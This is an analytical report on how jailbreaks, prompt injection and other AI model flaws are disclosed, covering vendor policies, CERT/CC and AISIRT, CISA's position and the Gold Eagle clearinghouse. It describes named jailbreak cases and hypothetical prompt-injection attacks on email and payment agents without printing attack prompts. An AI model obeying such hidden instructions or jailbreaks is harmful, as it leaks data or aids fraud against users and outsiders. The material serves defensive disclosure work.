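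### Why companies keep jailbreaks out of security channels

Many companies don't treat jailbreaks as security reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

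| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies usually accept reports of flaws that give an outsider access to data or to the company's property, and they more often reject reports of flaws that produce unwanted text. This pattern is fairly clear, although the numbers are small and a company that doesn't mention jailbreaks might still accept a report of one.

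Google gave Piao and colleagues the clearest reasons for this in its policy, saying that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason holds if the aim is to protect customers from each other, since jailbreaking your own chat doesn't expose anyone else's account. But it is a poor answer to CERT/CC's concern, because the recipient of a phishing email written by a chatbot is outside the session.

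OpenAI's policy says problems with models are unsuited to bug bounties because they aren't separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. This is a reasonable argument against paying for each one, but it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't want to hear about them. OpenAI has itself offered money for jailbreaks that get its models to answer questions about biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar argument from Google, that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree because there are methods that block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two claims are partly compatible, since a company may block a known technique quickly and still need years to make its models generally robust.

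Meta excludes AI problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. This rule is sensible for odd single replies, but it seems a weak reason to exclude a jailbreak that worked with nearly the same wording on eight services. Other companies told researchers in their policies that such behaviour was expected, that it had no measurable effect on security, or that they accepted a low risk to make their product more useful.

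Little had changed by August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes. Google asks people to report them using buttons inside its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no acknowledgement when they tried this and found nowhere to describe the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

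Both have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their account of which channels exist is easy to check, and it agrees with the earlier study.

These policies are probably the best explanation for the empty entries in CERT/CC's table. A coordinator normally writes to a company's security team. If that team's rules exclude jailbreaks, the team has no established way to decide whether the company is "affected", and it is easiest to leave the entry blank. DeepSeek did answer, saying essentially that a jailbreak isn't the kind of flaw the form covers.

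Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks might help someone prove negligence. A public statement under a CERT/CC note would be such a record, but that doesn't show that fear of lawsuits is why the companies stayed silent. OpenAI and Anthropic both left their CERT/CC entries blank in 2025, though the next year OpenAI at first supported a bill to limit developers' liability and Anthropic opposed it.

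### When one company's secrecy rules cover everyone's flaw

Developers that pay for jailbreaks can make them harder to share. Under the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company about the same jailbreak.

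If Kuszmar had first submitted Inception to a programme with such terms, he might not have been free to tell the other companies or CERT/CC. Someone who suspects that a jailbreak works on several models therefore has good reason to contact a coordinator before agreeing to any programme's terms.

A limited waiting period serves the same purpose as secrecy, which is to keep a dangerous prompt from being published while it still works on several chatbots. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 works roughly this way. It pays nothing and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

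Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation, modelled on CERT/CC, to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and arrange publication. CERT/CC's 2025 case partly supports their proposal. CERT/CC reached seven companies, none of which could keep the finding secret, but it couldn't get them to say publicly what they had fixed. A new organisation would have the same difficulty unless the developers had agreed to answer.

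### Five voice-agent companies, no statements

CERT/CC's closest later case is its November 2025 note, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), which concerns companies that build telephone agents on language models. It describes how a Retell AI customer could create agents that make large numbers of fraudulent calls. The cause was a lack of filters and limits on what the agents could do, so this is only partly a flaw in a model's behaviour. The note's text covers only Retell AI, but its table also lists Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI.

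| | Chatbot jailbreaks, April 2025 | Voice agents, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies in the table | 7 | 5 |
| Notice before publication | 17 to 50 days | 61 to 87 days |
| Public statements | 1 | 0 |
| Status other than "Unknown" | DeepSeek, for one jailbreak | None |
| Company named in the text but not in the table | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Reported changes | Unnamed vendors altered services | None |

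The voice-agent companies said less than the chatbot companies, although they had more time. In the chatbot case, X had 17 days, which may have been too few for a considered reply. Retell AI had 87 days, so lack of time can't explain why it published nothing. Some of these companies may have had no one to handle such a report, since many AI companies have no reporting channel.

Kriplani was more open about the outcome than CERT/CC had been in April. She wrote that CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with Retell AI and that the company had released no statement. She also recommended steps people could take without the company's help. She advised callers to avoid giving sensitive information to a voice agent, and developers to limit what agents can do and have a person approve risky or large-scale tasks.

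In each case CERT/CC's table covers only one layer of a product. The April table includes OpenAI but not Microsoft, which built a chatbot on OpenAI's models. The November table includes the companies that build voice agents but not OpenAI, whose models Retell AI uses. Piao and colleagues found that this problem begins with the reporter, who may not know which company's model an application runs on. Among model providers, 48% have a policy that mentions AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI companies. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either pass reports on or name the AI services they use. A coordinator could avoid the gap by notifying companies at both layers whenever it knows who they are.

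CERT/CC doesn't appear to have published another multi-company note about model behaviour by October 2026, though the count of its notes has gaps. Other organisations still receive reports of such jailbreaks. 0DIN's record dates disclosure to 14 July 2025 and publication to 12 February 2026, a wait of 213 days, which is more than four times the longest notice in CERT/CC's chatbot case. The record names exact models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, so customers can check whether theirs is listed, whereas CERT/CC's note names only the chatbots.

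## Does CERT/CC have the skills and staff to judge model flaws?

CERT/CC can judge faults in the software around a model and can tell whether a jailbreak gets past a chatbot's safeguards. It is much less able to judge how dangerous the resulting answer is, especially in biology or chemistry. Its parent institution, the SEI, added some expertise in 2023 by creating the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT).

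### What AISIRT does

AISIRT was partly operating in August 2023 and fully operating by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, which covers a 2024 conference talk. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) announced the team on 28 November. In the talk, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill, who directed the institute's CERT Division, said they had created the team because their data showed a continuous increase in attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI.

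Accounts of the team's remit differ. Infosecurity Magazine describes a focus on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use. Carnegie Mellon University includes everything from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure, but calls critical infrastructure the most important. If analysts are short of time, a flaw in a consumer chatbot could wait behind one in a military system. Consumer products aren't excluded, though, since both of CERT/CC's 2025 notes on model behaviour concern public chatbots.

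AISIRT has four parts:

- an incident response element, for organisations whose AI systems have failed or come under attack
- a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities
- a framework for managing vulnerabilities once someone has found them
- a situational awareness service, which keeps track of new threats

Most of AISIRT's members do jobs that an ordinary response team also needs. They include system and database administrators, network engineers, threat intelligence researchers and a team lead who can explain technical findings to the people affected. The main addition is machine-learning practitioners. The team calls in other specialists from the university and outside partners when it needs them.

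AISIRT has no separate reporting channel. People report AI flaws through CERT/CC's form, and analysts from both teams review the cases that arrive through FLARE-AI. CERT/CC then handles disclosure, CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes through its existing process. AISIRT seems to work as a pool of specialists for CERT/CC rather than as a second coordinator.

### Attack or defect?

An incident team first has to work out whether anyone attacked the system. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Touhill called this extremely difficult for AI systems, which are large, combine several programming languages and often run on cloud services from more than one company.

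Suppose a military depot uses cameras and a model to read crate labels, and the model starts confusing two kinds of crate. Someone may have put misleading stickers on the crates or tampered with the model. But a supplier may have changed the cameras, or staff may have installed a worse version of the model.

An analyst can narrow this down by running that morning's images through last week's copy of the model. If the old copy makes the same mistakes, the images have probably changed, which points to the stickers or the cameras. If it reads the labels correctly, the fault is more likely in the new model or the software around it. The analyst then has to inspect the crates or compare the files to find out whether someone caused the change on purpose.

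This test needs saved images and an old copy of the model, and the depot may have neither if another company runs the service. Touhill went further, saying that nobody can quite replicate a problem in generative AI because the model keeps learning as its data changes. That is misleading for most chatbots, because their parameters stay fixed between releases. Their replies vary for other reasons, such as the random choice of words. An analyst with a saved copy of the model and its settings can often get close to the original conditions. The obstacle is usually getting access to the system.

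### Staff and case numbers

The SEI didn't give staff or case numbers when it announced AISIRT, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Federal News Network includes any. Touhill spoke of "numerous reports" of incidents, including attacks on algorithms and supply chains. Some people were also scanning AI systems to learn about their models and design. He said that every AI vulnerability reported to CERT/CC was still under embargo, so outsiders couldn't check how many there were or how well the analysts had handled them.

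Touhill also said that the CERT Division shares information with more than 3,900 companies. Those contacts help CERT/CC find the right vendor, but they don't show how many people can assess a model.

CERT/CC has published at least 17 notes on AI products since February 2023, two of them about model behaviour. That averages fewer than five a year, which a small group could write. But the notes don't show how much time analysts spent on reports CERT/CC declined or cases it settled privately.

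CVE figures don't show the likely demand either, because they depend on what counts as AI. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* searched CVE records for the names of AI products and concepts and found 330 in 2025, up from 168 in 2024. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 for 2025, using eight categories that include traditional machine learning and graphics processors. Cisco Talos warns that CVE data doesn't capture jailbreaks, so both totals mainly reflect the kind of work CERT/CC already knows how to do.

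### What carried over from ordinary disclosure

After AISIRT's first six months, McIlvenny and Touhill concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They thought cybersecurity processes were mature and should continue to evolve to support AI. Similarly, CERT/CC first listed the challenges in its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and later recognised that AI systems share many of them.

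The old process works better at some stages than at others. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard for handling vulnerabilities. Its stages, in order, are discovery, reporting, checking and ranking the report, preparing a remedy, publication, and installation of the remedy by users.

McIlvenny and Touhill said in 2024 that tools for identifying AI vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". They advised developers to have testers attack an AI system throughout its development, when serious weaknesses are easier to correct. This would help when one company controls a model from the start, but a company that buys a finished model can test only what it receives.

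The reporting stage carried over best because CERT/CC could use the same form, contacts and rules on secrecy. According to Carnegie Mellon University, McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them.

The difficulties start when analysts check and rank reports. McIlvenny and Touhill found that the complexity of AI systems makes triage, diagnosis and troubleshooting harder, and that vulnerabilities occur throughout a system. An analyst may have to examine the training data, the model, the application and the hardware before knowing which vendor to ask for a fix.

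CERT/CC still depends on the vendor to fix flaws. Touhill described some of the reported problems as "self-inflicted wounds" by developers who had skipped good engineering practice in a rush to market. He and McIlvenny therefore recommended training AI developers in secure development. Such training could prevent many flaws like those in PyTorch Lightning, which loaded files without checking them. It would do much less to prevent jailbreaks, because no established engineering practice reliably stops them.

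CERT/CC can publish a note about either kind of flaw. A fix can be easier to install for a hosted chatbot than for ordinary software, because the company changes the service for everyone at once. Users of a downloaded model have to replace their copies, and developers who have modified the model may have to repeat their training.

McIlvenny wants AI researchers to study how security teams work and then improve whatever doesn't suit AI. That is good advice for researchers unfamiliar with coordinated disclosure, but analysts have to learn too. In its 2020 paper on machine-learning vulnerabilities, the SEI predicted that sorting reports would require new skills.

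### Code bugs and prompt injection

CERT/CC is well qualified to judge conventional bugs in AI software. Verifying the PyTorch Lightning flaws required knowledge of Python and file formats, but no judgment about how a model should behave. The note on those flaws was delayed for almost a year, but probably not for lack of knowledge about AI.

Prompt injection requires more analysis, because the analyst has to trace how outside text reaches the model and what the application then lets the model do. CERT/CC's notes on PandasAI and MS-Agent show that its analysts can do this work. They identified the code that trusted the model's output or failed to check a command properly, so their findings didn't depend on predicting every reply the model might give.

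AI agents could make such cases slower to resolve. Bieringer and colleagues expect agents to widen the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security. Suppose an agent reads a message through one company's email service, uses a second company's model to interpret it and sends money through a third company's payment tool. If hidden instructions in the message cause a payment, each company can plausibly say that its part worked as intended. CERT/CC has long experience with products built from several vendors' parts, but its analysts would have to understand all three services and persuade one of the companies to act.

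### Jailbreaks

Testing whether a jailbreak can work takes little specialist knowledge. CERT/CC's analysts did this for Time Bandit, but they published no success rate or retest.

The SEI probably has people who could measure success rates and retest fixes. The 2020 note on gradient descent shows an understanding of the mathematics of classifiers, and calculating a success rate is much simpler. Running hundreds of trials and reading the replies takes time, though. CERT/CC published both of its 2025 jailbreak notes within 50 days of first contacting a company, and that pace would be harder to keep up if every case included this testing.

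CERT/CC also needs its own evidence because it often can't rely on the vendor's judgement. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classifies 44% of vendors as not mentioning AI in their disclosure policies, and another 39% as either dismissing reports about AI or having no way to receive any reports.

Vendors that engage with a report can still dispute it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, which has many contacts among them, but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A coordinator with fewer contacts and no measured success rate would be in a weaker position in such a dispute.

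### Answers that only a specialist can judge

A security analyst can see that a chatbot has answered a forbidden question about a pathogen. To decide whether the answer is dangerous, someone has to know whether it is correct, whether it contains anything hard to find elsewhere, and whether an untrained person could use it.

Suppose a chatbot gives a laboratory procedure in ten steps, nine of which appear in textbooks, and the sixth contains a mistake. The analyst sees a detailed and confident reply. One microbiologist might say the mistake makes the procedure useless, and another that anyone with laboratory experience would notice and correct it. Running the prompt 299 times would show how often the chatbot answers, but not which microbiologist is right.

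AISIRT could ask a biologist at the university or elsewhere for help, since its structure allows for outside specialists. There appears to be no public account of it doing so. Sharing the transcript with more people would also increase the risk of a leak. The SEI works for the Defense Department and is probably better prepared than most coordinators to restrict access to sensitive material.

AI companies have some of the missing expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic run closed bounty programmes for such outputs, in which they grade findings against criteria that researchers can't see, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Each company has an interest in finding that its safeguards held, and outsiders can't check whether it grades honestly.

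CERT/CC can avoid part of the problem by judging only whether the chatbot refused. That is enough to pass a report to the vendor, but not to decide whether the case should be handled before a flaw that lets someone take over a server, or how much detail is safe to publish. CERT/CC made this kind of judgement when it called the 2025 jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but it didn't explain who had assessed the chatbots' answers.

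The SEI's definition leaves the matter unclear. McIlvenny said in 2024 that "vulnerabilities," as AISIRT uses the term, include traditional software flaws, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning, and flaws that lead to combined cyber and AI attacks. A jailbreak fits the second group because it defeats a safeguard. The accuracy of the biological information a jailbroken model gives doesn't fit any of them, although it may determine the harm.

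### Would a new body know more?

McIlvenny compares AI with industrial control systems and cloud computing, which also brought unfamiliar technology into security work. The comparison is fair for software bugs and agents, where analysts can learn how a new kind of product works. It is weaker for harmful content, because people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse to say, whereas a security analyst can ask a water plant's engineers what a valve should do and they will mostly agree. Experts may also differ over how much a particular chatbot answer would help an attacker.

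The critics' proposals address different parts of this problem. Cattell and colleagues propose a panel that would settle disputed reports. Bieringer and colleagues propose a third party that would monitor incidents and advise the people affected, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new organisation that would grade jailbreaks.

A body that dealt only with AI could keep biologists, chemists and statisticians on staff, and after enough cases it would have a consistent scale of severity. CERT/CC can't easily justify a permanent biologist if only a few of its cases each year involve biology. But a new body would have to recruit from the same limited supply of experts, and it would need years to gain the trust that vendors already have in CERT/CC.

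More experts wouldn't solve every problem either. Bieringer and colleagues list some of the harder ones, such as protecting a company's confidential data and models, and getting the right organisation to take responsibility for a flaw. Both depend on agreements with vendors. Cattell and colleagues' panel would need such an agreement before it could see confidential data.

Supporters of a new body can still favor existing methods. Bugcrowd praises the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center because it builds on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and HackerOne also sees potential in adapting cybersecurity's methods to AI. Both companies sell disclosure services, so they would benefit if AI developers adopted the same methods.

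The most practical option is probably a standing panel of outside specialists that CERT/CC can call on for the few cases that depend on dangerous knowledge. CERT/CC would manage the contacts and the timetable, and the panel would give a written severity rating with its reasons. Developers would still have to take the rating seriously, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience suggests that some would dispute it. But users would learn more from that dispute than from an "Unknown" in a vendor table. The SEI has left room for such a change, as McIlvenny estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of AISIRT's structure would need to evolve.

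### The flood of reports in 2026

Language models have made it much easier to search software for vulnerabilities, and the people who handle reports are struggling with the number that result. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (April 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports to the open-source projects he works on. He added that their maintainers were also using language models to write fixes and advisories.

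The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the subject on 30 July, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a live poll, participants said that their workloads had risen sharply, that the pace would be hard to sustain and that automation had brought limited relief. They complained of duplicates, false positives and reports of problems that the AI tool had made up. The participants had chosen to attend a forum about this problem, so the poll may overstate how common it is.

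Daniel Larson of CISA said that the authorities that assign CVE identifiers when no other authority covers a product increasingly get reports that concern abandoned projects or have incomplete technical information. He said these authorities depend on suppliers to confirm the findings, but many suppliers are overloaded too. CERT/CC handles a different queue from the one he described, but it also needs vendors to respond and sometimes assigns identifiers when nobody else will.

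The CVE catalogue had gained more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, compared with Trend Micro's count of 48,164 for all of 2025. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security objected to using words such as "apocalypse" to describe the rise in CVE numbers, pointing out that more organisations now report vulnerabilities and that only a small share need urgent action. He is right that the rise doesn't mean users face 39% more danger. That doesn't help coordinators much, though, because an analyst has to read a report before knowing whether it is urgent.

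His colleague Ben Edwards added that the number of published records can understate the increase in discoveries, since people still have to check each finding before it becomes a CVE record. This checking work builds up at the stage where model flaws already take the longest to handle.

A modest rise in reports of code bugs could leave a team no time for model flaws. A hypothetical team has 100 hours a week for checking reports. It receives 40 reports of code bugs and spends two hours on each, which leaves 20 hours for one jailbreak report. If the number of code reports rises by 25%, to 50, they take all 100 hours and leave none for the jailbreak.

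AI tools could free some of that time. If they cut the average check to 90 minutes, the 50 reports would take 75 hours and leave 25 for the jailbreak. At about 67 reports a week, the checks would take all 100 hours. Tools help most when a finding comes with a working demonstration, which several speakers at the forum recommended. They help less with a model flaw, because an automated grader can misjudge the model's replies and a person has to check its work.

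Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated code fixes he discussed needed no changes from a person, although people still reviewed them. When a developer instead retrains a model to stop a jailbreak, it has to find out whether the jailbreak still works in other wordings and whether the model has become worse at its ordinary tasks.

None of the ten AI notes counted for 2026 is about model behaviour. Pressure from code reports could be one reason, though CERT/CC hasn't said so. A coordinator could reserve some hours each week for model flaws, perhaps only those that affect several companies, where it can help most. Code bugs would then wait longer, including some that let an attacker take over a computer.

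## How does CISA say AI vulnerabilities should be reported and handled?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CERT/CC, has said since 2023 that AI is software and that its vulnerabilities should go through the existing disclosure process. That process works well for bugs in code and for prompt injections that leak data. CISA has been much less clear about jailbreaks that don't expose anyone's data, and a federal clearinghouse that opened in July 2026 seems to leave them out.

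CISA can influence how these reports are handled because it pays for much of CERT/CC's coordination work and for the CVE Program, and has its own disclosure team. It can also issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow, but it has no such power over the companies that make the software.

### "AI is a type of software system"

In August 2023, CISA officials Lai and Spring set out the agency's position in a post on its blog, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and that its makers should therefore build it to be secure by design. This means treating customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the product's retirement, and shipping a product that is safe to use with little configuration or extra cost. According to OODA Loop's *US CISA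 Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023), one practical reason to start early is that machine-learning code is especially hard and expensive to fix after release.

Christine Lai, then CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, then a senior technical adviser there, wrote in a post that AI engineers "must institute vulnerability identifiers" such as CVE IDs. Spring had co-written CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent and, three years before the post, a follow-up paper that left open whether machine-learning flaws should get CVE IDs. The post doesn't specify which flaws should get them. Its clearest example of bad practice is a conventional one, software that lets a model file run untrusted code.

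They also wanted makers to list models and training data in a software bill of materials, an inventory of the parts inside a product. This would help with the problem, raised in the 2020 paper, that nobody could tell which products contained which algorithms. The security camera's model, for example, derives from a flawed base model. If the camera's inventory named that base model, the owner could search for the name and find the flaw. But the search would work only if somebody had recorded the flaw under the base model's name and the developer who fine-tuned the model had listed where it came from.

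Lai and Spring acknowledged that inputs designed to fool a classifier are "practically different" from familiar failures to check input, even if the idea is similar. But they thought such problems mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure, because an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the computer that runs the model.

This order of work makes sense for the camera. An intruder could wear the printed T-shirt that hides people from the model, or could use an unpatched bug to log in and switch off the detector. The owner can fix the bug with an update today, but nobody has a complete fix for the T-shirt attack.

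### The roadmap and the playbook

In November 2023, CISA (2023) published a roadmap for its work on AI, with plans for 2023 and 2024. One plan was to run "an operational test of an AI vulnerability" through the coordinated disclosure process. CISA also wanted people to understand how "AI-specific vulnerabilities fit into the existing coordinated vulnerability disclosure process". That wording presupposes that they do fit, which the test should have checked.

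CISA doesn't appear to have published the result. CERT/CC's two notes on jailbreaks are a partial substitute, since those cases at least reached publication.

In the roadmap, CISA also planned to add AI vulnerabilities, along with "appropriate outputs" of adversarial machine learning, to the National Vulnerability Database. The database takes only flaws with a CVE identifier, so a flaw in a model would qualify only if a numbering authority had first accepted it as a vulnerability, which was far from certain in 2023.

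It is unclear whether CISA meant to include jailbreaks. It defined adversarial machine learning as attacks that cause behaviour "unintended by the system owner or operator", which easily covers jailbreaks. But its examples were manipulating training data, interfering with a model's classifications and extracting confidential information. The roadmap does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, although ChatGPT had been available for a year by then.

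CISA knew that AI researchers and security specialists used words differently, and its glossary gave two meanings of "assurance". For AI researchers, the term covers whether a system's results are valid, ethical and unbiased, while for security specialists it means confidence that a system enforces its security policy. CISA chose to use both meanings at once. People could therefore cite the first meaning to argue for including jailbreaks in the disclosure process, or the second to argue for excluding them.

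CISA planned a separate AI effort within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it works with companies. In January 2025 the Collaborative published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This sharing can warn many companies quickly, but unlike coordinated disclosure, it does not have to end in publication. The playbook is about cybersecurity, so it offers little guidance on cases where a chatbot gives forbidden advice without a security breach.

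CISA has since marked the roadmap "ARCHIVE". It wrote the roadmap partly to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In September 2025, CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page still linked to the 2023 blog post, next to a post on how testing AI by attacking it fits into established methods of evaluating software.

### The case for a single channel

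James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto proposed using the existing process in 2021, before CISA's blog post, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. Their proposal covered attacks that fool a model, poison its training data or copy it, as well as attacks on ordinary software flaws. They thought applying the same policies to all of these would show organisations how the weaknesses matter in practice and help them manage the risk.

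CISA argues that AI is software, so its makers should already be following the same practices as other software makers, including having a way to receive reports, an identifier for each flaw and a plan for fixing it. A new system for AI would give them a reason to put off adopting these practices.

A single channel also keeps reports of the same flaw together. Suppose attackers use the same hidden instruction against ten companies that use one email assistant. Six of the companies report it to CERT/CC and four to a database of AI failures. Neither organisation knows about all ten attacks, and the assistant's developer has to work out that the two sets of reports describe one flaw.

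The argument is weaker where it relies on vendors' existing procedures. Piao and colleagues found that many AI companies have no reporting channel. Others exclude jailbreaks. A finder who followed CISA's advice could reach a company's security team and learn that it doesn't handle that kind of report.

### Three reports

How far CISA's position reaches is easier to see with particular reports.

A model server is a program that receives requests over a network, passes them to a model and returns the replies. A badly formed request could exploit a bug in the server to run an attacker's command before the model processes anything. An analyst can reproduce the attack, the developer can release a fix, and administrators can find affected machines by searching for the CVE identifier. If attackers start using the flaw, CISA can order federal agencies to install the update. A separate channel for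 AI vulnerabilities would only delay this response, because most administrators would not be watching it.

CISA's approach also works if an email assistant follows instructions hidden in a message and sends a company's customer list to a stranger. The leak clearly breaks confidentiality, and the assistant's developer can prevent it by requiring approval before the assistant writes to an unknown address.

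The model inside the assistant would still tend to follow planted instructions, though, and other companies may have built products on it. A coordinator can use the disclosure process to warn those companies too, if it can find them. The inventories that Lai and Spring proposed would be more useful here than for the model server, because an outsider usually can't tell which model an assistant uses.

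The third report describes a jailbreak. Someone logs in to a chatbot with their own account and gets it to write a convincing phishing email, which its developer forbids. No data has leaked, and the developer's computers are working normally.

Lai and Spring's reason for dealing with ordinary bugs first, that an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the underlying system, doesn't apply here. Someone who wants a phishing email can jailbreak the model as a customer, using access the developer deliberately gave them, which is much easier than breaking in. Patching every server the developer owns wouldn't make the jailbreak any harder.

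Critics of the existing process add that the victims are outsiders, that there may be no patch, and that security analysts often can't judge the harm. For these reasons, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a separate organisation for jailbreaks, and Cattell and colleagues propose a wider category of "flaw".

A supporter of CISA's position could reply that reports sent through one channel can still be handled differently. CERT/CC, which has already published notes on jailbreaks, could take in every kind of report and send some to different experts. That would keep the information together and meet part of the critics' objection.

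This reply describes CERT/CC better than CISA. CISA's new portal is for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE ID, and the CVE rules allow a numbering authority to decide that evading an imperfect filter doesn't count as a vulnerability. CISA could therefore reject a jailbreak reported there without contradicting anything it wrote in 2023. It had already failed to help David Kuszmar with the Time Bandit jailbreak.

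CISA is right about the model server and the email assistant. For jailbreaks, it has a slogan but no procedure. People who find jailbreaks would benefit if CISA either agreed to accept reports of them or named an organisation that does.

### Gold Eagle: flaws that AI finds

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He ordered the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could take part voluntarily.

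The clearinghouse's name could mean that it collects vulnerabilities in AI systems or that it uses AI to handle vulnerabilities in other software. The order suggests the second meaning, because it gives the clearinghouse the job of coordinating scans for "software vulnerabilities", confirming the results, and setting priorities for repairs and patch distribution. The order contains nothing on jailbreaks or other unwanted model behaviour.

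The order's background also fits this reading. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order was a response to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials worried that defenders would face more flaws than they could patch.

The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. A senior official told reporters that the aim was to avoid wasting effort on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN). Engineers from government and industry would confirm, rank and fix what the scans found. An official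 quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described the vulnerabilities as "AI discovered", and *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), written by lawyers for Inside Privacy, called them "AI-derived".

The tasks in the order hardly fit a flaw in a trained model. A team can scan thousands of computers for a faulty version of a program and then distribute one patch, but it can't scan a network to find out whether a chatbot will write a phishing email. Only the chatbot's developer can change the model. The one argument for a wider reading is that such a flaw qualifies if the order is taken literally, because it doesn't define "software vulnerabilities" and CISA has insisted since 2023 that AI is software.

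Gold Eagle could handle a bug in AI software, such as the model-server bug, just as it would handle a bug in a web browser. It could probably also handle some prompt injections, if the fix is a change to the application's code.

Carnegie Mellon University sees a place for CERT/CC and FLARE-AI in a federal clearinghouse. If that clearinghouse is Gold Eagle, the university would need to persuade the Treasury to extend it to model behaviour, or accept that Gold Eagle will use only the reports about code.

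### Models that the government reviews before release

The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, based on a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Trump explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

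The assessment covers what a model can do to other people's systems. The order does not specify who should be told if an outsider later finds a way around the model's safeguards.

This gap is odd because a jailbreak can undo the precautions that made a powerful model seem safe to release. Suppose a model can break into most company networks, but its safeguards refuse 999 out of 1,000 requests to do so. A finder then discovers a jailbreak that works half the time. An attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards on each try rises from 0.1% to 50%. The government's assessment of the model's abilities would still be correct, but its account of how easily the public can use them would be badly out of date.

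The administration reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged cyberattack jailbreak, so it already has reason to take such flaws seriously. A jailbreak of that kind is a security problem even under a narrow definition, but Gold Eagle's published aims still don't include it.

### Who does what in October 2026

People who want a federally funded body to act on a vulnerability now face at least three operations:

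| Operation | Run by | What it handles | Position on model behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC's platform, VINCE | SEI at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities that anyone reports | Two notes on jailbreaks in 2025 |
| VINCE-NT | CISA | Vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE ID, including those in AI products | Unclear |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and CISA | Software vulnerabilities found by government and industry | No mention of it in the executive order |

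The Record describes Gold Eagle as housed in the Treasury, but there is still some doubt about who runs it day to day. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration hadn't named an agency to oversee daily operations, or explained how it would protect sensitive data or connect Gold Eagle with CISA's existing programmes. Like CERT/CC, Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix anything.

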